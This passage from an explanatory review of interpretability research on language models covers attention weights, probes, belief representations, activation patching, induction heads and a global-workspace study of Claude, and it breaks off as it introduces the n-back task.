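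*Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in language models that predict human behaviour from written descriptions of experiments. The models often rely on accidental patterns in the data, and in new experimental conditions their predictions can be badly wrong or even reverse a true relationship. A theory that identified the real causes of people's choices should do better when conditions change. Centaur's predictions were still successful, but the criticisms make it less likely that it predicts people's choices by using the same processes people use to make them.

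Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for an explanation that people could understand. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using expert ratings, and a simple rule accounted for only some of their choices. The researchers looked at choices that only Centaur had predicted and used them to improve the rule until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The improved rule describes steps that a person might follow, such as counting favourable ratings and giving more weight to the better expert, and psychologists can test each step in new experiments.

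## Evidence from reading a network's internal activity

Recordings of a network's internal activity can help when behavioural tests leave several explanations open. But recordings alone show only which internal states accompany which answers. Such a state may be a side effect that doesn't help produce the answer, just as engine noise gets louder at high speed but doesn't move the car.

### Attention maps

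Attention weights are among the easiest of a network's internal numbers to read. Researchers often display them as a heatmap, with darker shading for words that have larger weights. Suppose a network classifies a film review as negative, and the darkest word is "waste" in "what a waste of time". The heatmap alone does not establish that the network gave this answer because it attended to "waste".

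Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using recurrent networks with a single attention layer rather than transformers. They reasoned that if they do, words with large weights should also be important by other measures, and moving the weight to other words should change the prediction.

Neither expectation held up well. One of their other measures ranked words by how much the prediction changed when each word was removed. They compared this ranking with the ranking by attention weight, using a statistic that is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no relationship. On film reviews it averaged only about 0.3. They then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often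 found some. For one review containing the phrase about wasted time, the new weights favoured "was" instead of "waste", and the network still gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive.

A likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention layer weights them. The vector at "was" may contain information from "waste" and many other words, so a large weight at that position is not a large weight on the word "was" itself. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, attention weights agreed much better with another measure of importance. A transformer's vectors also mix information from different positions, so a heatmap of its upper layers can be misread in the same way.

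Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the substitute weights did not belong to any trained network. A network computes its attention weights with parts that were trained together with the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation of a prediction does not make the first one false. That is true, but if the network would have given the same answer with its weight on "was", it did not matter much that the weight was on "waste".

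Their experiments showed that the answer depends on the task. When sorting news articles into world and business news, a network scored 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with learned weights. Attention can hardly explain the predictions of a network that performs almost as well without it, so they set such tasks aside. On the remaining tasks, they gave a simple network attention weights from various sources and measured how well it classified texts. The scores in the table combine the share of positive cases the network found with the share of its positive predictions that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

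| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes in hospital records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained the imitating networks to make almost the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. The original weights were much more useful to the simple network, so they do contain information about which words matter. (On a fourth task, identifying the type of a patient's anaemia, the imitator's weights were just as useful.)

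Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the imitators should worry anyone who wants a faithful explanation, one that describes what the network actually did. A heatmap may still offer a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a reader. Whether attention weights can be changed without changing the predictions also seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method produced imitators for classification but not for answering questions or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

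### Attention weights and human reading

Some researchers test attention weights against data from people. Much of this work is about sentences such as "The key to the cabinets are rusty", in which a nearby plural noun makes the wrong verb easier to overlook. According to cue-based retrieval theory, a reader who reaches "are" has to recall its subject. The reader's memory compares cues such as "subject" and "plural" with all the earlier words at once. "Key" matches the "subject" cue and "cabinets" matches the "plural" cue, so "cabinets" interferes.

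In 2021 Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis pointed out that an attention head works similarly to cue-based retrieval from memory. In their comparison, the query corresponds to the cues, the keys to the features of the words in memory, and the attention scores to how strongly each word is activated. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, they analysed a few heads whose attention weights tended to link verbs with their subjects.

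*Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval* (Ryu and Lewis, 2022) used entropy to measure how spread out the attention weights were at each word. For two nouns, entropy is 0.47 bits if the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 bit if they are equal. Entropy followed the theory's predictions about interference. It also helped predict how long people spent reading a word, even after controlling for how improbable the word was.

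The comparison has limits, because in the theory, bringing another word into focus takes effort and is prone to error. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) points out that GPT-2 small would perform 144 retrievals at every word. That study instead used a network with a single head, which also removes the need to choose among heads. If a researcher checks 144 heads with a test that gives false positives 5% of the time, about seven will pass by chance, so the researcher should also test the chosen heads on new sentences.

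*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention also operates on grammatical structures. The second predicted reading times better, but each contributed something the other did not. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) measures how much attention weight runs from the verb to the correct noun and to the misleading one. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) tests whether larger language models follow the principle from human memory research that a cue works to the extent that it overlaps with what a person stored at the time.

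Reading times give these researchers an independent check that a heatmap lacks. However, successfully predicting reading times mainly supports a claim about people, that their recall resembles a head's calculation. It is weaker evidence about why a network gave a particular answer. Researchers here have also compared attention heads most closely with memory retrieval rather than attention, which is odd given the heads' name.

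### How a probe works

Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what the information is. To find that out, researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. A researcher who wants to know whether a network's vectors contain each word's part of speech would proceed as follows:

1. Run many sentences through the network and save the vector at every word from one layer.
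2. Label each vector with the correct answer, such as "noun" or "verb".
3. Train the probe on most of the vectors. It receives only the vectors and never the sentences. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight, adds up the products to get a score for each label, and picks the label with the highest score.
4. Test the probe on the remaining vectors.

If the probe is accurate, the vectors may contain the part of speech in an easily readable form. But the probe may also have learned the task itself, for instance by memorising the usual labels of individual words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. The network could not have learned these labels in training, so a probe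 has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, an older recurrent language model, with 45 possible labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

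All three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the second probe could have done so largely by memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change what we conclude about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second. They may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to recognise.

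*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a good score on random labels may not be due to the probe. If the vectors identify each word, they also contain the information needed to look up its random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing control tasks with a measure of how briefly the labels can be described given the vectors.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the shortcut they want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All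 50 real probes in the main analysis outscored their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### Information the network may not use

A selective probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the ink the printer had available. Someone finding their way with the map uses only the information about the streets, so for that person the map represents the streets but not the ink.

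Yetman therefore requires a representation to do more than carry information. The system must be able to exploit the information, exploiting it must enable the system to behave reliably under varying conditions, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. These requirements matter because information is easy to find. Hewitt and Liang note that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from the vectors, as long as they preserve all the information in the text.

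A probe may recover information that the network does not use. If a model has to say which name in a list came last, a probe might read the number of letters in each name from the model's vectors, although the task does not require this. The probe might also read the order of the names, which the task does require, but the model could still produce its answer from some other state. The same is true when a probe recovers an earlier item during the n-back task. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to alter it inside the network, for example by activation patching, and see what happens to the answer.

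### Conditions for a belief

Parts of speech are fairly simple to read from a network's activity, because linguists agree on the correct labels and on what a network might do with them, but beliefs are harder. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. Under one rule, a person who gives rain a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect 79 cents for saying so, but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain of rain. A language model cannot receive the money and might not be motivated by it.

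*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. It sets out four conditions for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to match facts that the model should have learned. A probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell was over 80% accurate on sentences about common facts, but none of those sentences contained negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probe on some other negated sentences. The probe had apparently detected something that correlates with truth only in positive sentences.

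Coherence requires a probe's readings to be consistent with each other. If a probe classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it should classify the negation as false and a rephrasing as true. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone is not enough, because a state that represented what most Westerners believe would also be roughly coherent.

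Uniformity requires one way of reading a network's internal state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If each sentence's vector is a point in space, a linear probe looks for a direction along which true sentences lie further than false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that this direction can differ between positive and negated sentences about cities. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that later research found two directions, one for truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. This may be why the earlier probe failed.

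To meet the use condition, a model must rely on the internal state as a believer relies on a belief. Suppose a model is told that it is raining and must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher shifts its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. The expected change is obvious for grammar, since making the model treat "people" as singular should make "is" more likely than "are". For beliefs, it depends on what else the model is doing, because a model that tells the truth and one that lies would use the same belief to give opposite answers.

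Researchers can test the first three conditions by observation, but the fourth generally requires an intervention. Similar conditions would apply to a claim about memory. For example, a state that stores the names on a list should contain the right names in more than one task and affect the network's answers.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four conditions without being a belief, because it might instead be an acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman described acceptance as treating something as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent of fraud and reason from that assumption, yet not trust him with her own savings.

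Acceptances affect what people do, occur in many areas of life and have to be fairly coherent. Philosophers distinguish them from beliefs by looking at what happens when circumstances change. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas an acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede think that probes are too coarse to detect this difference. A probe trained on true and false sentences learns which activity goes with which label, and nothing in that training distinguishes believing a sentence from accepting it. They conclude that researchers must observe a model's behaviour across varied contexts, by changing the prompt, the earlier conversation or the available tools.

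The approach of studying a network's behaviour before its internal activity comes from neuroscience. In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues criticised their field for studying brain circuits in great detail while neglecting the behaviour those circuits produce. They doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Biologists have to know that birds fly by flapping their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute.

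Their other example is a fish that finds objects in the dark with a weak electric field. Scientists had studied how its brain responds to electrical signals that cover the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish communicating, while prey affects only a small area. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

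The example supports part of Friedman and Duede's argument. The scientists learned which signals to use by observing behaviour, but they still had to study how the fish processed those signals to find the mechanism.

The argument about acceptance also allows for evidence from a model's internal activity. Researchers could give a model the same facts about a bridge in two prompts, one asking for a guess in a quiz and the other asking whether to send a school bus across, and run a probe for truth on both. If the model advises against crossing while the probe's reading for "the bridge is safe" stays the same, the model may have a stable belief-like state and a separate way of allowing for risk. If the reading changes with the stakes, the state looks more like an acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for probes would be a research task in itself, but this is a practical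 difficulty and doesn't show that the method cannot work.

Behaviour alone could not easily settle this case, because both explanations predict the same advice. One of Friedman and Duede's examples similarly leaves several explanations open. Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This helps predict what a model will do after a long conversation, but the models may have changed their beliefs, accepted a position for the rest of the conversation, or continued in the style of the preceding text. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that the result can stand without any reference to beliefs.

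Their argument therefore defeats the claim that a successful probe is enough to identify a belief, but it does not rule out evidence from internal activity in general. They accept that methods for studying this activity are worth pursuing and deny only that these methods provide the largest part of the explanation. Research on grammar already combines behavioural and internal evidence. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, base their claim that language models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences on behavioural tests, probes and interventions.

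### Putting behaviour first

Krakauer and colleagues study behaviour in order to explain what the brain does. They want researchers to know what an animal achieves, and under what conditions, before they look for the circuits responsible. Their approach differs from the behaviourism of Skinner, who thought that a science of behaviour could skip the inner link they want to explain.

Friedman and Duede's test for belief is also compatible with beliefs being inner causes of behaviour. The test requires only that behaving in a certain way across contexts is evidence of belief, whereas a logical behaviourist would say that believing something is nothing more than behaving that way. Similarly, a patient's fever, cough and response to antibiotics are evidence of a bacterial infection, but they are not the infection.

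Friedman and Duede come closest to Watson when they suggest that scientists can answer many practical questions about language models without deciding whether the models have mental states. For example, a company may be able to find out when a chatbot's answers become unreliable by studying only the answers. Watson made this approach a rule for all of psychology, while Friedman and Duede recommend it only where the question allows. It is not enough when a researcher claims that a model failed because its working memory was full.

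## Evidence from changing a network's internal activity

A model's vectors may contain every name on a list even if the model doesn't use those names to answer. Researchers test whether it uses them by changing the vectors and running the model again.

Networks suit this kind of experiment better than brains. A researcher can run the same text through the same weights twice, changing a single activation in the second run. Any difference in the answer probabilities is then due to that change. Neuroscientists can stimulate or damage part of a brain, but they cannot return the animal to exactly the same state and try again.

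### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component, for example by replacing an attention head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. If the model can then no longer identify which name on a list came last, the head contributed to that ability.

Ablating an attention head by setting its output to zero can exaggerate the head's importance, because later layers may never have received zeros from it in training and may fail for that reason alone. Ablation can also hide a head's importance, because other heads sometimes compensate for the missing one. Researchers call this compensation the Hydra effect.

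Activation patching copies internal activity from one run into another. Suppose a model receives "The capital of France is", and a researcher scores the answer by ln P(Paris) − ln P(Rome). The score is 3, so "Paris" is about 20 times as probable as "Rome". In an altered run, with "Italy" instead of "France", the score is −1. The researcher then repeats the altered run but copies in one part's activity from the run about France, such as the vector at the country's name in one layer. If the score rises to 1, patching this part has recovered half of the difference:

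(1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2 / 4 = 0.5

The prompt still contains "Italy", but the model now prefers "Paris", so the activity in that part affects the answer. This doesn't mean that the part accounts for half of the effect. Another part might recover 80% by itself, because two parts can carry the same information and their shares need not add up to 100%. The researcher can check for such duplication by also copying the part's activity from the run about Italy into the run about France. If the model still answers "Paris", something else in the model can supply the information that the part normally provides.

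The choice of altered prompt also limits what patching can find. Both of these prompts ask for a capital, so patching between them can locate information about the country but not about what is being asked.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a network's internal vectors as it runs, or increasing that direction's strength. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss an example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer, found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when a picture, or a text in any of several languages, was about the Golden Gate Bridge. They held the direction at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form. It replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

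Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses this direction to produce its output. The experiment shows that the direction can affect answers, but it may affect them much less at the strengths that occur in ordinary text. A better test would be to remove the direction from the model's activity during a conversation about the bridge. If the model uses the direction, removing it should increase mistakes about this bridge more than mistakes about other bridges.

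### Induction heads

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers often test it with a repeated sequence of random words, such as "light cat table water light cat". "Table" rarely follows "cat" in ordinary text, so a model that predicts "table" next has probably used the earlier part of the prompt.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked this ability to induction heads, which work together with heads in earlier layers:

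1. At each position, a head in an early layer gives most of its weight to the word just before and copies that word into the running vector. The vector at the first "table" now also carries the information "preceded by cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head computes a query that matches keys with the information "preceded by cat". The first "table" therefore gets the highest score.
3. The induction head copies "table" into the vector at the second "cat", which makes "table" more probable as the next word.

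*Making sense of transformer success* presents this as a mechanistic explanation of in-context learning. It identifies parts, what they do and how they fit together, as the mechanists demand, but in-context learning includes much more than continuing a repeated sequence. Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, also point out that researchers worked out these steps in two-layer networks, and that heads in large models probably behave in more complicated ways.

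Even a two-layer network can do the task in more than one way. At the second "cat", the early head may instead find the first "cat" and copy its position. The later head then uses that position to find the word after it, "table". The later head's attention weights would look the same in both circuits. A researcher could distinguish them by removing the information "preceded by cat" from the vector at the first "table". This should break the circuit that matches words and leave the one that copies positions working.

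### Comparing heads with human recall

Psychologists study episodic memory with free recall, in which people see a list of words one at a time and then recall them in any order. Someone who has just recalled the fifth word tends to continue with a word from nearby in the list, and more often with the sixth than the fourth. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this by a mental context that changes gradually as the words go by. In its simplest form:

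new context = ρ × old context + β × latest word

β sets how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps its size constant. If β is 0.7 and all the words are different, ρ is about 0.71. After "light, cat, table", the context has a weight of 0.70 on "table", 0.50 on "cat" and 0.36 on "light".

CMR links each word in a list to the context just before it. Suppose "light" came before "cat" in the list, and "table" and "water" came after. When a person recalls "cat", that word enters the current context. The contexts linked to "table" and "water" also contain "cat", but the one linked to "light" doesn't, so "cat" is a better cue for the words that followed it. Recalling "cat" can also bring back the context in which the person first saw it, which is a cue for its neighbours on both sides. When β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and CMR recalls the list in exact order. When β is 0.7,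 CMR sometimes skips words, as people do.

Ji-An and colleagues showed that CMR's equations resemble the circuit that copies positions. In both, a word retrieves information about its earlier occurrence, which then retrieves the word that came next. That information is a stored context in CMR and a position in the transformer. CMR also has to build its context word by word, whereas a transformer has all the positions available at once.

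They then gave language models a sequence of random tokens twice and measured induction heads' attention scores at different distances from the current token's earlier occurrence. In GPT-2 small, scores were higher within two positions of that occurrence than four or more positions away, and higher after it than before it. CMR, with four parameters fitted to each head, described these scores much better than a four-parameter bell curve. For the 20 strongest induction heads in 12 models, the average error was 0.11 for CMR and 1.0 for the bell curve.

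A bell curve is a weak baseline, though, because an induction head's scores peak sharply at the next word. Other formulas with a sharp, lopsided peak might fit as well as CMR, and a comparison with other theories of memory would be more informative. A close fit also doesn't always mean that a head has the human pattern. CMR closely fits some heads that mostly attend to the earlier occurrence of the same word, but people in free recall hardly ever repeat the word they have just said.

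As the models' predictions improved during training, the fitted values of β rose and ended in the range found in people. Ji-An and colleagues suggest a reason from research on human memory. A value somewhat below 1 lets people continue even if they have forgotten the next word, because the context is also a cue for the words after it. This explanation is less convincing for a transformer, which still has the exact list in its input.

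To test whether these heads matter, Ji-An and colleagues ablated the 10% that CMR fitted best and ran the models on 2,000 ordinary texts. They measured in-context learning as the prediction error at the 500th token minus the error at the 50th. If the error falls from 3.5 to 3.0, for example, the score is −0.5, and a lower score means the model benefits more from the longer context. In most of the models, removing the CMR-like heads reduced this benefit more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

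The ablation results are good evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning, but not that their resemblance to human recall matters. Ablation removes everything a head does, and Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some other feature of the heads could be responsible. A more specific test would leave the heads in place and change only their pattern of attention, such as by removing the weight on words further away than the next one. If in-context learning then got worse, the spread of attention that resembles human recall would matter too.

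### A global workspace in Claude

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 to explain consciousness. The theory describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and largely independently. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader, who can describe an image that comes to mind but has no access to the processing that controls breathing or turns lines and curves into words. The workspace can hold very little, so information competes to enter it.

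Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in Anthropic's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. By "conscious" they mean that information is available for report, reasoning and control, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences. They started with reportability and developed a method called the Jacobian lens:

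1. Choose a layer and measure how a tiny change to the running vector at one position would affect the last layer's vectors at that position and later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix, J.
3. Multiply a vector h from that layer by J and convert the result into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vectors into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that h tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the effect of h in a particular text.

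For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Because the lens gives each token its own direction, the researchers could swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vectors and leave the rest unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

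Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, typically by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have identified the animal before computing the answer. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions because they affect the model's output, so that effect is not surprising. They therefore also obtained vectors for concepts without using the lens, and divided each into a combination of a small number of lens directions, which they call the concept's component in the "J-space", and a remainder. The table gives the percentage of swaps that succeeded when the model had to name an item it had been asked to think of, such as a sport, and when it answered questions with an unstated middle step.

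| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Questions with a middle step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A swap succeeded in the naming task if the new item was among the model's five most probable answers, and in the questions if the expected answer was the most probable. The J-space part accounted for only about 6% to 15% of the variation in these vectors but most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. The interventions show that the model relies on the two parts very differently, even though a probe might have found the concept in both.

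### Flexible and automatic tasks

Global workspace theory also predicts that routine tasks can proceed without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its vectors. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected when the passage contained a French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages.

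"Spanish" appeared in the lens readings equally often in all these tasks, so the readings alone would have suggested that it mattered equally in each. The selective effect of the swap is much better evidence than a general decline in performance would have been.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated middle step, but barely affected sentiment judgements or multiple-choice answers. It also impaired arithmetic much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

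The reason some tasks need the J-space is less clear. Removing it hurt performance on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice questions about facts, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will depend on it. They suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space. That would make the theory's prediction true by definition, much as in Skinner's example of explaining drinking by thirst. To test the prediction, researchers have to classify the tasks before removing anything.

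### Capacity, ignition and broadcasting

About 25 lens directions were active at a time, but this overestimates the number of separate ideas, because "whale", "ocean" and "swimming" may all be active after the model reads "shark". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 unrelated words. At any point in the list, only about six of the words already read were among the top 25 lens readings in at least one layer of the workspace. A single layer usually had one or two. This number stayed the same as the list got longer, with recent words replacing older ones. If the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the readings once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read.

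Neuroscientists who work on the theory say that information enters the human workspace suddenly, and either completely or not at all. They call this ignition. To look for something similar in a neural network, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in ordinary sentences with a mixture of two countries' initial vectors. As they changed the proportions of the mixture, the vectors in the early layers changed gradually. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the vectors switched abruptly from one country to the other.

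They also found signs of broadcasting. Feed-forward networks amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads copied lens directions between positions especially faithfully. In one experiment, the researchers added a concept to the model's vectors and asked whether it noticed an inserted thought. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with these heads intact and in 9% after the researchers ablated them. Ablating random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate.

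### Replies to the workspace study

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the study. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern theory, welcomed it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They noted that signals looping between regions sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer's activity passes through the layers once for each token. Successive layers and the tokens the model writes and then reads again may partly make up for this.

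Their first draft also objected that the study had not demonstrated ignition and that 25 concepts was far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. Anthropic's researchers responded with the experiments on mixed countries and word lists. Dehaene and Naccache thought the new results suggested a limited capacity, though they could not tell whether its limits resemble people's.

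Anthropic's researchers also used a test based on one in which people have to avoid a response that comes to mind automatically. They gave the model a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. When they ablated the direction for "France" in early workspace layers, the model became about five times as likely to fail when asked for a different country. This is better evidence about suppression than the models' Stroop results, because the same ablation hardly affected the model's ability to name France.

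Patrick Butlin and three colleagues were more cautious in their part of the *External commentary*. They accept that some of the model's representations are especially available for report and reasoning, but are not yet convinced that these form a unified system. Different mechanisms might make different representations available. The lens would still detect all of these representations, because it selects directions that affect the model's output, and such directions would unsurprisingly also influence other parts of the network. Finding a common process that controls which information enters the J-space would support a single workspace, but Gurnee and colleagues have not identified such a process.

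Butlin and colleagues also note that the lens has a separate direction for each token. Many concepts have no single-token name, and some have several, such as "dog", "Dog" and "chien". A real workspace might therefore only partly overlap with the J-space.

Outsiders can't repeat the full study because Anthropic does not release the weights of its models. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the research does not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

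### More than one explanation

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues objected that several circuits may fit the same behaviour. The two circuits for continuing a repeated sequence are one example. A simpler example is a network that has to report whether exactly one of two lamps is on. One circuit could check whether at least one lamp is on and then rule out the case where both are. Another could check for "left on, right off" and for "right on, left off". Both give the correct answer for all four combinations.

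Researchers can distinguish the circuits by intervening on a part that only one of them has. If a network uses a separate part to rule out the case where both lamps are on, silencing that part should make the network answer "yes" in that case. But some networks may contain both circuits, each able to do the task alone, and it would then be a mistake to look for a single correct explanation.

Researchers don't need to know which circuit a network uses to make a claim that is true of every plausible one. For example, both circuits for repeated sequences find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it, so a researcher can claim that the network does this without knowing which circuit is correct. To claim that the network looks up positions, the researcher has to rule out the circuit that matches words.

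Denis Sutter and colleagues raised a more serious problem in the same year, arguing that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match almost any algorithm to a network. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model adds 47 and 85 by carrying a 1. They need a mapping that specifies which internal states represent "carry 1" and which represent "carry 0". They then switch the model from one kind of state to the other and check whether its answer changes as it should.

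If researchers can make the mapping as complicated as they like, it may compute the carried digit from the original numbers. It can then translate "change the carried digit" into whatever adjustment to the vectors produces the expected answer. The test would succeed even if the network does not carry, because the mapping computes the carried digit itself. Powerful probes have a similar problem, since they can learn a task themselves.

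Researchers can guard against misleading fits by allowing only simple mappings, such as one direction for each quantity, and by fixing the mapping before testing it on new texts. They can also fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights, or to an algorithm known to be wrong. If these fits are equally good, the original fit is not evidence that the trained network uses the algorithm. However, simple mappings may miss a quantity that the network stores in a more complicated form.

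Gurnee and colleagues partly meet these conditions. They computed the direction for each word in advance, then used the same swap in different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the expected answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. Because they did not adjust the directions for each question, the successes are hard to attribute to a flexible mapping. The many failures show that the method is far from complete. Number words did especially badly, either because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens cannot detect them in the form the model uses to store them.

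### From a mechanism to a psychological name

A correct account of a mechanism doesn't settle what to call it. "Find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed" describes an induction head without psychological terms, and the ablation results don't depend on whether anyone calls it memory. Ji-An and colleagues compare these heads with human episodic memory, while Dehaene and Naccache list the lack of an episodic memory as a difference between Claude and people. The two claims are compatible because the comparison is about the order in which people retrieve items, whereas Dehaene and Naccache mean lasting changes in the brain after an event.

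The term "workspace" has more support, because the theory behind it suggested experiments that could have failed. Dehaene and Naccache proposed one such experiment, based on the idea that people need conscious access to connect two events separated by a delay. In the version for language models, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of distracting words between them varies. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impairs prediction of the last word when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent.

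Experiments with lists of unrelated words come closer than error counts to showing the limited store implied by "its working memory is full." But the researchers measured which words were active, not whether the model made mistakes. Words that dropped out of the readings also remained in the context, where attention heads could still retrieve them. To link the limit to errors, researchers would have to show that a model fails when a task requires more items than the J-space can hold, and that restoring the missing item there corrects the answer.

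## The n-back task: one result and four explanations

Language models fail on the n-back task, a common test of working memory, in much the same way as people. Researchers have offered four explanations: limited capacity, misunderstanding of the task, imprecise attention, and interference between the items to be remembered. The behavioural results fit more than one of these, so researchers have also read and changed the models' internal activity during the task.

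In the task, a person sees a stream of letters and says for each one whether it is the same as the letter n places earlier. In the 2-back version, a short sequence might go as follows:

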